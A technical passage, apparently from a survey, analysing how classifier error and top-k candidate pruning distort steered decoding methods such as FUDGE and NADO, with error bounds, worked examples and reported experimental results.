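### Separating violations from distortion

An identity that Kim and colleagues prove makes it possible to measure the two effects separately. Let v be the violation rate of q, and let q′ be the distribution of its valid outputs alone. Then

KL(g‖q) = KL(g‖q′) + log(1/(1 − v))

The first term measures distortion among the valid outputs, and the second depends only on the violation rate. At 100 tokens, the classifier that gives c a relative score of 0.01 has a first term of zero, because it treats a and b alike, and a second term of about 0.50. For the classifier that overrates a by 10 per cent, the first term is about 0.11 and the second is zero. The total alone doesn't show which problem a method has, since a total of 0.11 could occur with no violations or with violations in about 10 per cent of outputs.

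Reducing one term can increase the other. Yang and Klein mention that multiplying the classifier's raw outputs by a constant could strengthen FUDGE's control, but they decline to do so because the result would no longer follow the rule for conditional probabilities. Squaring every score has a similar effect. In the "no c" task, it would reduce the relative score of "c" from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the violation rate at 100 tokens from 39 to 0.5 per cent. But it would also increase a 10 per cent overrating of "a" to 21 per cent, and raise the statistical distance in that example from 0.19 to about 0.37.

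### How errors accumulate

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gave an early analysis of how classifier error affects the whole output. Its method, NADO, resembles FUDGE but always trains the classifier on texts from the base model, labelled by whether they satisfy the constraint. The classifier scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so the method does not need to prune candidates.

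Their bounds compare the classifier's score for a prefix with its scores one token later. Let

n(s) = (sum over tokens v of p(v | s) × f(sv)) / f(s)

For the exact h, the averaging identity makes n(s) equal to 1 everywhere. Multiplying the steps of reweighted decoding, as for the exact rule, gives

q(x) = p(x) × f(x) / (f(start) × the product of n(s) over all the prefixes s of x)

For a valid text, dividing g(x) by q(x) then gives three factors:

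g(x)/q(x) = [f(start)/h(start)] × [h(x)/f(x)] × the product of n(s)

Suppose that f(s)/h(s) lies between 1/δ and δ for every prefix. Each of the two bracketed factors is then below δ, and each n(s) is below δ², because both its numerator and its denominator can be off by a factor of δ. For a text of L tokens, the whole expression is below δ^(2L + 2). Taking logarithms and averaging over texts from g gives the first result of Meng and colleagues:

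KL(g‖q) < (2L + 2) × ln δ

For δ = 1.1 and 100 tokens, the bound is about 19, far above the divergence of 0.11 in the example with the overrated a. The gap is large because the bound covers the worst case, and the example is far from it. But the example's divergence, like the bound, grows in proportion to length, by about 0.0011 per token.

The second result concerns consistent scores, for which n(s) = 1 at every prefix. The product then disappears, and the bound is 2 × ln δ for outputs of any length, or about 0.19 for δ = 1.1. The classifier that overrates a is inconsistent, because after any prefix without a c, its average score one token later is 1.05 times the true h(s), while its score for the prefix itself is either 1.1 or 1 times h(s). Its divergence exceeds 0.19 after about 170 tokens.

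Rohatgi and colleagues explain that consistent scores are the exact values for some other target, in which each finished text x has weight f(x) instead of b(x). Reweighted decoding samples exactly from that target, so errors can't compound. If all scores are within 10 per cent of their true values, their theorem limits the statistical distance from the intended target to about 0.44 at any length. Their bound for inconsistent scores is about 44 at 100 tokens, which is uninformative because statistical distance can't exceed 1.

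A classifier trained by regression need not be consistent. Training a second language model r and multiplying the score by r(v | s)/p(v | s) whenever the text s gains a token v makes the scores consistent by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier experiments found such implicit scores more effective for choosing single tokens. However, reweighted decoding with these scores reproduces r, which is a language model with a softmax output and can therefore still violate the constraint, as a fine-tuned model can.

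Consistency therefore limits distortion but does not rule out violations. Both bounds assume that f(s)/h(s) is limited at every prefix, but the ratio is infinite at a doomed prefix with a positive score, where h(s) = 0. With consistent scores, the violation rate is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all violating texts, divided by f(start). Suppose that one base-model text in a thousand is valid, and that the classifier scores valid finished texts 1 and violating ones 0.0001. The violating texts then contribute about 0.0001 to f(start) and the valid ones 0.001, so about 9 per cent of outputs violate the constraint. If valid texts are rarer, violating texts must score closer to zero to keep the violation rate the same.

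Meng and colleagues added a penalty for inconsistency to NADO's training. In CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence containing given keywords, NADO raised keyword coverage from 87.0 to 97.1 per cent. When they removed the penalty and trained for longer, keyword control remained good but text quality declined. This decline fits the theory, although text quality is only an indirect sign of distortion. *DiNADO* (2023) later analysed flaws in NADO's design and proposed corrections.

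### Why a low training loss is not enough

The bounds above require a small relative error at every prefix. Training minimizes an average error, usually over texts from the base model, but reweighted decoding reaches different prefixes. Under the exact conditional distribution, a prefix s appears with probability p(s) × h(s)/Z, so it can be up to 1/Z times as common as in the base model's texts. If Z is 0.001, errors that affect 0.01 per cent of the base model's prefixes of a given length may affect 10 per cent of the prefixes of that length under the conditional distribution.

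The "no c" task is an extreme case, since only about 1.6 in a billion of the base model's texts still contain no c after 50 tokens. A training set of 10 million texts would probably include none of these. At a text length of 100, a classifier that gives every prefix the same tiny score, such as 10⁻¹⁸, would have almost no training error, because almost every label is zero. But it would provide no control, because equal scores leave the base model's probabilities unchanged.

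Meng and colleagues describe training the classifier as extraordinarily difficult when the base model rarely satisfies the constraint. To address this, they use a partly trained classifier to help draw training texts, which produces more valid texts, and weight the texts so that the expected loss stays the same. This trains the classifier on examples from the region that steering will reach, but it does not bound the error there.

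Could a better sampling algorithm make do with an average guarantee? Rohatgi and colleagues examine three natural candidates and show that none is enough.

A classifier can have a small average relative error under the base model and still lack information needed to sample from the target distribution. In one example, the base model writes H random bits. The target gives half of its probability to a single text, H/2 zeros followed by a secret string, and spreads the rest evenly over all texts that begin with H/2 zeros. The classifier is exact for the first half of the text but ignores the secret string in the second. The base model rarely produces prefixes that match the secret string, so when H is 100, the average ratio between the true value and the score is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Yet no algorithm that relies on the base model and these scores can determine which text should make up half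 its output.

A valid output can be very hard to find even when the classifier's absolute error is small at every prefix. Suppose the constraint accepts only one secret text of H bits, and the classifier gives every prefix in the first half a score of zero and is exact after that. The true probability h that a prefix leads to the secret text is tiny in the first half, so for H = 100 the error never exceeds about 10⁻¹⁵. But an algorithm has to guess about 50 bits correctly before it gets a positive score, which takes on the order of 10¹⁵ attempts.

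A small mean squared error in the logarithm of the score does not guarantee accurate sampling, even if the error is small under both the base model and the target distribution. In the counterexample, texts from the target whose first bit is 0 usually follow a secret string. The classifier scores every prefix that begins with 0 as if it had matched the string so far. These scores are correct for most texts from the target but wrong for those that depart from the string, which a sampler needs to recognize. At least a quarter of the target's probability then belongs to texts that the algorithm produces less than 1/2^(H − 3) times as often as it should. This result applies to algorithms that cannot check finished texts.

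Rohatgi and colleagues find an average condition that is enough for a weaker goal, in which their sampler with deletion gives most valid texts at least a reasonable fraction of their proper probability. The condition requires both f/h and h/f to be close to 1 at every length, on average over prefixes from the exact conditional distribution. They leave open when standard training achieves this. The condition places no limit on the scores of doomed prefixes, because the exact conditional distribution contains none.

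One result even requires positive scores for doomed prefixes, which have no valid continuation. If every score is within ε × Z of the true h, adding ε × Z to all of them meets the result's condition. The addition protects viable prefixes whose scores are too low, but it also gives every doomed prefix a score above zero. Those positive scores would allow violations without an exact check of the finished text.

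### Adding the scores of several classifiers

When FUDGE adds the log-scores of separate classifiers for the parts of a constraint, it in effect multiplies their scores. For two parts, A and B, the exact completion probability is

P(A and B | s) = P(A | s) × P(B | s, A)

The product of the two separate scores estimates P(A | s) × P(B | s). This equals the joint probability P(A and B | s) if A and B are independent given the prefix s, meaning that knowing whether the finished text will satisfy A does not change the chance that it will satisfy B. Choosing the next token requires only that the product be wrong by the same factor for every candidate, because rescaling then removes the error.

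When the factor differs between candidates, the sampler can choose tokens with the wrong probabilities even if each classifier is perfect. Suppose the base model starts with one of two tokens, u or w, with equal probability. After u, half the continuations satisfy both A and B and the other half satisfy neither. After w, half satisfy only A and the other half only B. A and B each have probability 0.5 after either token, so the product is 0.25 for both tokens. The sampler therefore picks u and w equally often, even though no continuation of w satisfies both A and B.

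Yang and Klein state the assumption explicitly, and they also rely on it outside the three parts of the couplet rule. In formal translation, they assume that formality is independent of the meaning of the Spanish source, and the classifier reads only the English text. If the source is full of slang, a formal ending is less likely than it would seem from the English prefix alone, and the classifier cannot account for this.

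For topic control, Yang and Klein use a list of words associated with the topic and a classifier that predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text. They acknowledge that the words may not be fully independent. For example, "planet" and "orbit" tend to occur together. If each appears in 10 per cent of continuations, and always with the other, then both appear in 10 per cent, but multiplying their probabilities gives 1 per cent. Requiring every word on the list would also be too strict, so they model the topic as four words chosen at random from the list and add the average log-score for such a selection. This is a further approximation, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average probability.

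A single classifier for the whole constraint would not need the independence assumption, but it would need training examples that satisfy every part. Yang and Klein's 10 million training passages contained essentially no correct couplets. Metrical lines, rhymes and sentence endings are each far more common, so separate classifiers could learn from the same passages.

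## Mathematical analysis of candidate pruning

Even a perfect classifier would not make FUDGE exact, because FUDGE considers only the base model's 200 top-ranked candidates at each step, and that ranking does not depend on the constraint.

Write T(s) for the k tokens with the highest base probabilities after the prefix s. The pruned sampler picks a token v from T(s) with probability

q(v | s) = p(v | s) × f(sv) / (sum over tokens w in T(s) of p(w | s) × f(sw))

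and gives every other token probability zero. The exact rule would give each token probability p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s). Adding this up over the excluded tokens gives the discarded probability:

D(s) = (sum over tokens v outside T(s) of p(v | s) × h(sv)) / h(s)

D(s) is the chance that exact conditioning would choose a token that pruning excludes. It equals m × r / h(s), where m is the total base probability of the excluded tokens, r is their average completion probability, weighted by base probability, and h(s) is the same average over all tokens. A small m therefore doesn't ensure a small D(s). If the excluded tokens are much more likely than average to lead to a valid text, pruning 10 per cent of the base probability can remove most of the probability of valid texts.

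### An example with three candidates

Suppose only three tokens can come next, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and every later step follows the exact rule wherever a valid ending is still possible.

| Token | Base probability | Completion probability | Product | Probability under the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

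With k = 2, the sampler drops *green* and always picks *blue*. Every output is still valid, but texts beginning with *green*, which should make up 75 per cent of the output, never appear. With k = 1, only *red* is left, and its score is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the sampler has nothing to choose. If every doomed prefix scores exactly zero, pruning alone therefore never causes a violation, but it can distort the output or stop the sampler.

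If the classifier gives *red* a score of 0.01 instead of zero, the product for *red* is 0.006, even though every text that begins with *red* violates the constraint.

| Candidates kept | Discarded probability | Chance of picking red |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.006 / 0.126 = 4.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.006 / 0.036 = 16.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.006 / 0.006 = 100% |

The classifier makes the same error in all three rows. Pruning amplifies it by removing the valid alternatives that *red* has to compete with. In general, pruning multiplies the odds of choosing a doomed token by

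(share of the doomed tokens' products that pruning keeps) / (share of the viable tokens' products that pruning keeps)

With k = 2, this ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, so the odds of *red* rise from 1:20 to 1:5. The ratio can also be below 1, in which case pruning makes violations rarer.

### Losses over a whole text

The probability lost to pruning can look negligible at one step but be large over a whole text. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) derives the distance between two samplers that cut off the same ranked list of tokens at different points. The argument requires only that one candidate set contain the other, so it also applies to a sampler with exact scores before and after pruning. The statistical distance between the exact sampler and its pruned version is D(s) at a single step. Over a whole text, if the pruned sampler never gets stuck, the distance is the probability,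 under the exact conditional distribution, that a text contains at least one discarded token.

If pruning discards 1 per cent of the valid probability at every step, it has excluded 63 per cent of the exact distribution after 100 tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that to keep the distance between two samplers below 0.1 over 1,024 tokens, the probabilities they retain may differ by only about 0.01 per cent per step on average.

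The distance is also an upper limit on the difference in violation rate, but the actual difference can be far smaller. When Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of samplers on school mathematics problems, the gap in accuracy was at most 2.4 per cent of the limit they computed. Two samplers can produce almost entirely different texts and still be correct equally often. A large discarded probability is therefore evidence of distortion but, by itself, only weak evidence about violations.

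### Dead ends

With k = 1, the three-candidate sampler fails immediately. In practice, a pruned sampler may not fail until several tokens after the choice that caused the failure. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which no word may have more than five letters. A model can generate "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The next token has to start a new word, but the base model assigns high probability to "age". Some valid continuation still has positive probability, so the prefix is viable, but the top k tokens may all be invalid.

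Exact scores do not prevent this. Suppose that k = 2 and that the sampler chooses between u and w, which have equal base probability. After each of them, one more token completes the text:

- after u, two doomed tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a valid one has 0.2
- after w, a doomed token has probability 0.95 and a valid one has 0.05

The completion probabilities are h(u) = 0.2 and h(w) = 0.05, so with exact scores the sampler chooses u 80 per cent of the time. Pruning then removes the only valid token after u, and the sampler cannot continue. If the classifier instead gives a score of 0.01 to tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, and scores all others correctly, the sampler continues but violates the constraint. The overall violation rate is then about 83 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the same classifier without pruning.

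*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that constrained generation ordinarily assumes that at least one acceptable next token exists, and that an algorithm can drop this assumption if it is allowed to backtrack. When no candidate is acceptable, a program could also look further down the ranking or return nothing. Plain reweighted decoding does none of these, and with a classifier that never outputs zero, it would not detect the problem.

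Pruning can even prevent a text from ending. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) construct a model that always finishes its texts when it samples from the whole vocabulary, but that ranks the end marker last at every step. Pruning only the lowest-ranked token makes every text infinite. They found milder versions of the problem in trained models. When a small GPT-2 model always took its most probable token (k = 1), 37.9 per cent of its continuations of Wikipedia passages had not ended after 500 tokens. For two types of small recurrent network, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, the rates at k = 1 were about 12 per cent and 1.5 per cent, but at k = 2 both were about 0.01 per cent.

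Their remedy is to add the end marker to the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. A limit on length would also stop the text, though not necessarily at a valid ending. The remedy could extend to any constraint that depends on a short, known list of tokens. For example, a model that writes couplets could always keep the possible rhymes among its candidates.

### Training for the pruned sampler

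In the example with u and w, the scores are correct for a sampler that nobody is running. The completion probability h describes the unpruned base model. For the pruned model, the corresponding quantity is

hₖ(s) = (sum over tokens v in T(s) of p(v | s) × hₖ(sv)) / (sum over tokens v in T(s) of p(v | s))

with hₖ(x) = b(x) for finished texts. Here h₂(u) is zero and h₂(w) is still 0.05, so a sampler that used these values would always choose w and then finish correctly. To learn hₖ instead of h, a classifier would need training texts that the base model wrote under the same pruning rule.

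With exact values of hₖ, the pruned sampler would never violate the constraint or get stuck, as long as hₖ is above zero at the start. The proof is the same as for the exact rule, with the pruned model in place of the base model. But the outputs would follow the pruned model's conditional distribution instead of g. This distribution omits texts with an excluded token. It also gives the remaining texts the wrong proportions, because the pruned model divides by the retained probability at each step, which raises the relative probability of texts that pass through steps where pruning removed a lot of probability.

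Valid training texts may also become rarer. In the three-candidate example, 12 per cent of the base model's texts are valid. With k = 2, the base model picks *blue* a third of the time and a tenth of those texts are valid, so the valid share falls to 3.3 per cent.

### Pruning before and after reweighting

FUDGE prunes twice in the couplet and topic tasks. After narrowing the vocabulary to 200 candidates and scoring them, Yang and Klein apply top-k sampling with k = 10 to the reweighted probabilities. In translation they always take the candidate with the highest reweighted probability.

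These later cuts rank tokens by p × f, not by p alone. In the three-candidate example with the faulty score, the products are 0.006 for *red*, 0.03 for *blue* and 0.09 for *green*. Keeping the two tokens with the highest products removes *red* and gives *blue* and *green* their correct probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75. Keeping only the top token leaves *green*, which distorts the output distribution but doesn't violate the constraint. If the scores are exact, keeping the k tokens with the highest products discards the least valid probability of any choice of k tokens.

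Pruning after the scores are applied can still fail when the base model gives a very high probability to a token that cannot lead to a valid output. If the base probabilities were 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, with the same scores, the products would be 0.0096, 0.003 and 0.009. *Red* would have the largest product, so keeping only one token would select it every time, compared with 44 per cent of the time without pruning.

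A late cut also saves no classifier evaluations, since it needs the scores first. FUDGE's early cut saves the time, and its late cut can only choose among the candidates that the early cut keeps. Suppose the last word of a line has to rhyme and only three of the 200 candidates can lead to a rhyme. The final ten then include at least seven tokens that cannot lead to a rhyme, each with a small positive score. Yang and Klein tried other sizes for the early cut, but only in topic control, where no strict rule decides whether a text passes.

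### Texts that retries cannot recover

Rejection sampling with an exact checker removes every violation from a pruned sampler's output, but it does not restore the texts that pruning excluded. A text containing an excluded token has probability zero in every draw, so reweighting the accepted texts cannot restore it either.

In the three-candidate example with k = 2 and the faulty score for *red*, the checker accepts five drafts in six, and every accepted text begins with *blue*. Without pruning, it accepts about 95 per cent of drafts, and three quarters of the accepted texts begin with *green*. A user who looked only at the acceptance rates would think both samplers work well. With k = 1, every draft begins with *red* and the checker rejects them all, although 12 per cent of the unpruned base model's texts are valid.

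Some guarantees take pruning into account. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining the meaning of generated programs, calls constrained decoding complete up to top-k sampling if it can return every valid text that unconstrained top-k sampling can produce, with at least the same probability. This definition prevents the constraint checker from excluding any of those texts, but top-k itself can still exclude valid texts, including all of them.

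### What pruning saves and when it helps

The main argument for pruning is that it reduces computation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so scoring only 200 of them cuts the number of classifier evaluations per step by a factor of about 250. Lipkin and colleagues note that current vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and that checking every token can be prohibitively slow when the constraint is an arbitrary program.

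How large k has to be depends on the task. *Chandomitra* (2025), a study of computer-written Sanskrit verse, measured how often constrained decoding satisfied the metre completely:

| Candidates | Outputs that fail the metre | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70% | 0.160 s |
| 25 | 0.14% | 0.219 s |
| 50 | 0.07% | 0.413 s |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.741 s |

We would expect this pattern if a small k sometimes leaves no token that fits, and *Chandomitra* gives the same explanation. Increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 100 nearly doubled the latency and had no visible effect on the failures. The remaining failures may have another cause, or they may require tokens ranked below the top 100.

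Lipkin and colleagues save evaluations without pruning, for constraints that a program can check one token at a time. They draw a token from the base model, check it and, if it fails, remove it and draw again. This gives exactly the same distribution as checking the whole vocabulary, and typically takes two or three checks per step. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per text instead of 6.91.

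A similar procedure works for a classifier with scores between 0 and 1. The decoder draws tokens from the base model, accepting each with probability equal to its score, until one is accepted. The accepted token has the same distribution as under reweighted decoding over the full vocabulary. This takes about eight draws on average in the three-candidate example, but about 10,000 when the completion probability is 0.0001, so pruning looks attractive again in that case.

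Pruning can also prevent violations. In one version of the "no c" task, the base model picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classifier gives c a hundredth of the score it gives to a and b. Without pruning, about 10 per cent of 100-token texts and 67 per cent of 1,000-token texts contain a c. With k = 2, none do, even without a classifier. Pruning also doesn't distort the output, because the only token it removes is doomed.

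This case differs from the three-candidate example in how probable the valid texts are under the base model. Pruning helps when violations come from tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, such as a stray character in otherwise well-formed code, but it hurts when the constraint requires something the base model would rarely write, such as a rhyme. People most need steering for the second kind of constraint, since a base model that already satisfies the constraint needs little steering.

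### Human word choices outside the candidate set

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pruning excludes the tokens that human writers chose. The study ran passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia through five open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, and checked at each token whether the writer's choice was among the candidates that a given rule would keep. Top-k sampling excluded 18.1 per cent of the human choices at k = 10, 8.1 per cent at k = 50 and 5.6 per cent at k = 100. The median human choice ranked first or second, but occasional choices far down the model's ranking raised the mean rank to between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text.

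The tokens that pruning excludes are often in informative words. In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, pruning with k = 10 excluded 42.4 per cent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0 per cent of those in function words, such as articles and prepositions.

A fixed k works badly where many words would fit, because it keeps the same number of tokens whether the probability is concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. A probability floor, which keeps every token above a set probability, keeps more tokens at such points. With a floor of 0.0003, the candidate set averaged 91 tokens and excluded 4.2 per cent of human choices. Nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total (here 90 per cent), averaged 86 tokens and excluded 8.8 per cent.

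None of these figures measures how often outputs violate a constraint. The study involved no constraints, and when pruning excludes the writer's word, another word may satisfy a constraint equally well. The figures also don't show how many whole passages pruning makes impossible to generate. If exclusions were independent, a rate of 5.6 per cent per token would leave about 0.3 per cent of 100-token passages with no excluded token, but Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another.

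In the study, the base probability that pruning removes, m, averaged about 8 per cent at k = 50. For a step with m = 0.08, the formula D(s) = m × r / h(s) gives a discarded probability of 8 per cent if the excluded tokens are as likely as the average token to lead to a valid text. Since r cannot exceed 1, D(s) is at most 16 per cent when the completion probability h(s) is 0.5. When h(s) is 0.08 or lower, D(s) can take any value up to 100 per cent. Couplets are in that range, because the base model almost never completes one correctly, and the words that decide a rhyme are usually content words. Pruning probably discards more there than the human figures suggest, but measuring this would require completion probabilities for the excluded tokens, which FUDGE never scores.

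## Experiments on steered decoding

FUDGE never scores the tokens it excludes, so its test results combine the effects of pruning and classifier error. Experiments with newer models have the same limitation, and they show how often steered decoding succeeds but provide much less evidence about why it fails.

### FUDGE's results in 2021

For the couplet task, Yang and Klein used the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Each method received the first line and had to write the second. Generation stopped when the line had ten syllables and closing punctuation, or after the eleventh syllable, which counted as a failure.

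FUDGE had a success rate of 44 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a base model fine-tuned on texts labelled for meter, rhyme and sentence endings. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradients to change the model's internal state during generation, scored zero, as did the unsteered base model. With 154 lines, FUDGE's rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so chance does not plausibly explain its lead.

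Yang and Klein trace most of the failures to the rhyme or to the requirement that the line end a sentence on its tenth syllable. One failed line, "would you still have loved that child for that? I'm", correctly rhymes with "time" but breaks off mid-sentence, and they list it as a syllable-count error. Some lines also end in extra punctuation.

Other failures were unavoidable. One of Shakespeare's first lines ends in "prognosticate", which is not in the checker's pronouncing dictionary, so the checker cannot count any second line as a rhyme. Z is then zero, and even exact conditioning has nothing to sample from. Yang and Klein do not report how many first lines have this problem, so we don't know the highest success rate any method could reach.

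Their list sorts the failures by which part of the rule each line broke, so it does not identify the cause. When a rhyme is missing, the classifier may have overrated a word that does not rhyme, the 200 candidates may not have included a rhyme, or the later cut to ten tokens may have removed it.

Topic control has no exact checker. Yang and Klein generated 420 texts of 80 tokens, three for each combination of seven topics and 20 openings. Three crowd workers compared each text with one from the base model and marked which was more on topic, or chose "both" or "neither". They marked 78 per cent of FUDGE's texts as on topic, against 16 per cent of the base model's. Because the question was comparative, these figures don't purely measure how often the texts satisfied the topic constraint. In comparisons with three other methods, FUDGE's share was between 74 and 76 per cent. Some of its texts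 missed the topic completely, including one on "space" that was about a laser treatment that kills cells.

The translation test used transcripts of informal Spanish conversations. A classifier trained on a different kind of text from FUDGE's own classifier estimated the probability that each English translation was formal. FUDGE raised the mean estimate from 0.41 to 0.48 for a translation model fine-tuned on such conversations, and from 0.45 to 0.51 without fine-tuning. FUDGE often only corrected punctuation or added a capital letter. BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, hardly changed for the fine-tuned model (22.0 before, 22.2 after). Rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model raised the mean estimate to 0.97, but BLEU fell to 9.6 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

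A mean formality estimate of 0.48 does not determine how many translations are formal. Suppose a translation counts as formal if its estimate is at least 0.5. If every estimate were 0.48, no translation would count as formal. If 48 per cent of the estimates were 1 and the rest were 0, 48 per cent of the translations would count as formal.

### Changing the candidates, the classifier and the control strength

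Yang and Klein also varied FUDGE's settings in topic control. Control strength here is the target number of topic words in the text. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, in this case the original GPT, and lower values usually indicate more natural text.

| Candidates | Control strength | Topic score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.54 | 48.9 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.59 | 40.7 |
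| 400 | 4 | 0.61 | 49.4 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.49 | 38.6 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.76 | 56.5 |

The topic score is the average number of different held-out words in a text. Yang and Klein chose the held-out words by finding, for each word on the topic list, a closely related word that was not on the list. Every text with at least one held-out word adds at least 1 to the total, so a score of 0.59 means that at least 41 per cent of the texts contained none. The crowd workers marked 78 per cent of the texts as on topic, so many of those texts contained no held-out words.

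The score rose with the number of candidates, from 0.54 to 0.61, as we would expect if pruning excludes useful topic words. But if the counts vary about as much as counts of independent rare events, each score has a standard error of about 0.04 over 420 texts, and the whole rise could be due to chance.

Even a reliable rise in the score would not show how many violations pruning causes, because the score does not sort texts into passes and failures. Topic control is also an easy test of pruning, because a topic word can appear anywhere in 80 tokens, whereas a rhyme has to appear in one particular place. Yang and Klein did not repeat the test on couplets, where their checker could have counted the violations. Even 400 candidates are less than 1 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary.

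A separate test used simplified classifiers. The original classifiers had dedicated components for processing the required rhyme sound or topic word, while the simplified ones attached this information to every input word. Success on couplets fell from 44 to 39 per cent, a difference of about eight lines, and the topic score rose from 0.59 to 0.62, but both changes could be due to chance.

Neither test isolates classifier error. Isolating it would require comparing against the exact completion probability h, or at least measuring how far each classifier's scores were from h. Changing the architecture replaces one set of unknown errors with another, and both versions considered only 200 candidates. The classifier's errors remain when only the number of candidates changes, and the harm from pruning depends on those errors.

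Control strength had the clearest effect. Raising it from 2 to 8 increased the topic score from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5. This loosely resembles the effect of squaring the scores in the "no c" task, which reduces violations but increases distortion. The difference is that raising control strength also changes the target. Texts that must contain eight topic words would be less typical of the base model even under exact conditioning, so higher perplexity alone is not evidence of distortion.

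Low perplexity is also not evidence of good text. Yang and Klein tested a cruder method that adds a fixed bonus to the score of every topic word. On 60 validation texts, doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 raised the average number of topic words from 0.57 to 1.90 and lowered perplexity from 34.7 to 14.5. The texts had become repetitive, which made them easy to predict. The ratio of different word pairs to text length fell from 0.74 to 0.09.

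### Results from 2025 and 2026

Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, used FUDGE to keep a language model's Japanese conversation at a beginner's level. The base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is the largest in the recent tests of FUDGE, with 72 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as GPT2-Medium. The classifier predicted a sentence's difficulty level from its opening. They could not apply FUDGE to GPT-4 Turbo, which they used for the other methods, because FUDGE needs the model's full next-token probabilities.

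Six university students held one six-turn conversation with each of four systems, without knowing which was which. After every turn, the student said whether the reply was understandable overall and highlighted any unknown words. With FUDGE, the students understood 83.3 per cent of the replies (30 of 36). With a simple prompt asking for easy language, they understood 39.4 per cent. They understood 58.3 per cent with a more detailed prompt, and the same share with a method that generated five replies and chose the easiest.

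This is strong evidence of an improvement for these six students, and the judges were the system's intended users. But making 83.3 per cent of replies understandable is far from a guarantee. If failures were independent, only about a third of six-turn conversations would be understandable throughout. Jin and colleagues point out that one incomprehensible turn can derail a conversation.

In 75 simulated dialogues, 13.3 per cent of the tokens in FUDGE's replies were above the target level, compared with 15.7 per cent for the simple prompt. The replies averaged about 76 tokens, so few would satisfy a stricter constraint that banned every word above that level.

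The method also departs from the exact next-token rule. Jin and colleagues took a weighted average of the two models' raw scores instead of multiplying their probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on the classifier and 0.2 on the base model. At that setting, if the base model considers one token 10,000 times less likely than another, its contribution to the average makes that token only about six times less likely. The replies still remained fluent, and Jin and colleagues suspect this was because they considered only the base model's top 50 tokens, which would guard against very unlikely words.

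In a second test of FUDGE, how often replies satisfied the constraint depended heavily on the attribute. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) applied FUDGE to DialoGPT, a dialogue model with 176 million parameters, on a test set of 1,286 everyday exchanges. According to separately trained classifiers, 77.0 per cent of the replies had the requested emotion, but only 41.1 per cent performed the requested act, such as asking a question. ECO decoding, which varies the control strength from step to step depending on how certain the base model and the classifier are, raised these rates to 81.0 and 46.4 per cent.

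Shin and colleagues tested Director, but not FUDGE, on larger models. Director is a similar method that builds the classifier into the language model. Larger base models did not improve its control. It produced the requested emotion in 79.9 per cent of replies with the smallest model, 75.7 per cent with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 75.4 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

SConE, the method in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025), has the lowest failure rates. It uses a classifier for finished texts instead of a prefix classifier. For each of the top k next tokens, SConE drafts a continuation with a second model and runs the classifier on the result. It then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the average score of similar continuations without generating them. SConE takes this average as its estimate of h and multiplies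 it by the token's base probability, as usual.

SConE was tested on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with 400 openings, half of them toxic. The model wrote ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each opening. Without steering, 37.25 per cent of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. With SConE, one opening did (0.25 per cent), so between one and ten of the 4,000 continuations were toxic, a rate of 0.025 to 0.25 per cent. However, the same classifier was used to steer the model and to judge whether its continuations were toxic.

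Steering a model towards a constraint does not always require a trained classifier. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. The constraints were 180 regular expressions, patterns that a program can check exactly. Their method uses the pattern and the model's current token probabilities to calculate how likely the draft is to match, and steers the draft to increase that likelihood. Even with this guidance, between 4 and 32 per cent of the outputs did not match.

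### What average scores hide

An average over several attributes can be high even when few texts have all of them. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) retested 12 systems on common data. When PPLM had to control both sentiment and topic, 59.7 per cent of its texts had the right sentiment and 86.6 per cent the right topic. The average is 73.2 per cent, but only 51.9 per cent of the texts met both requirements. Lorandi and Belz note that earlier work typically reported the average.

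Yang and Klein's couplet rate is an average over 154 different first lines, so it cannot show whether the failures are concentrated on particular lines. Determining that requires sampling repeatedly from the same prompt.

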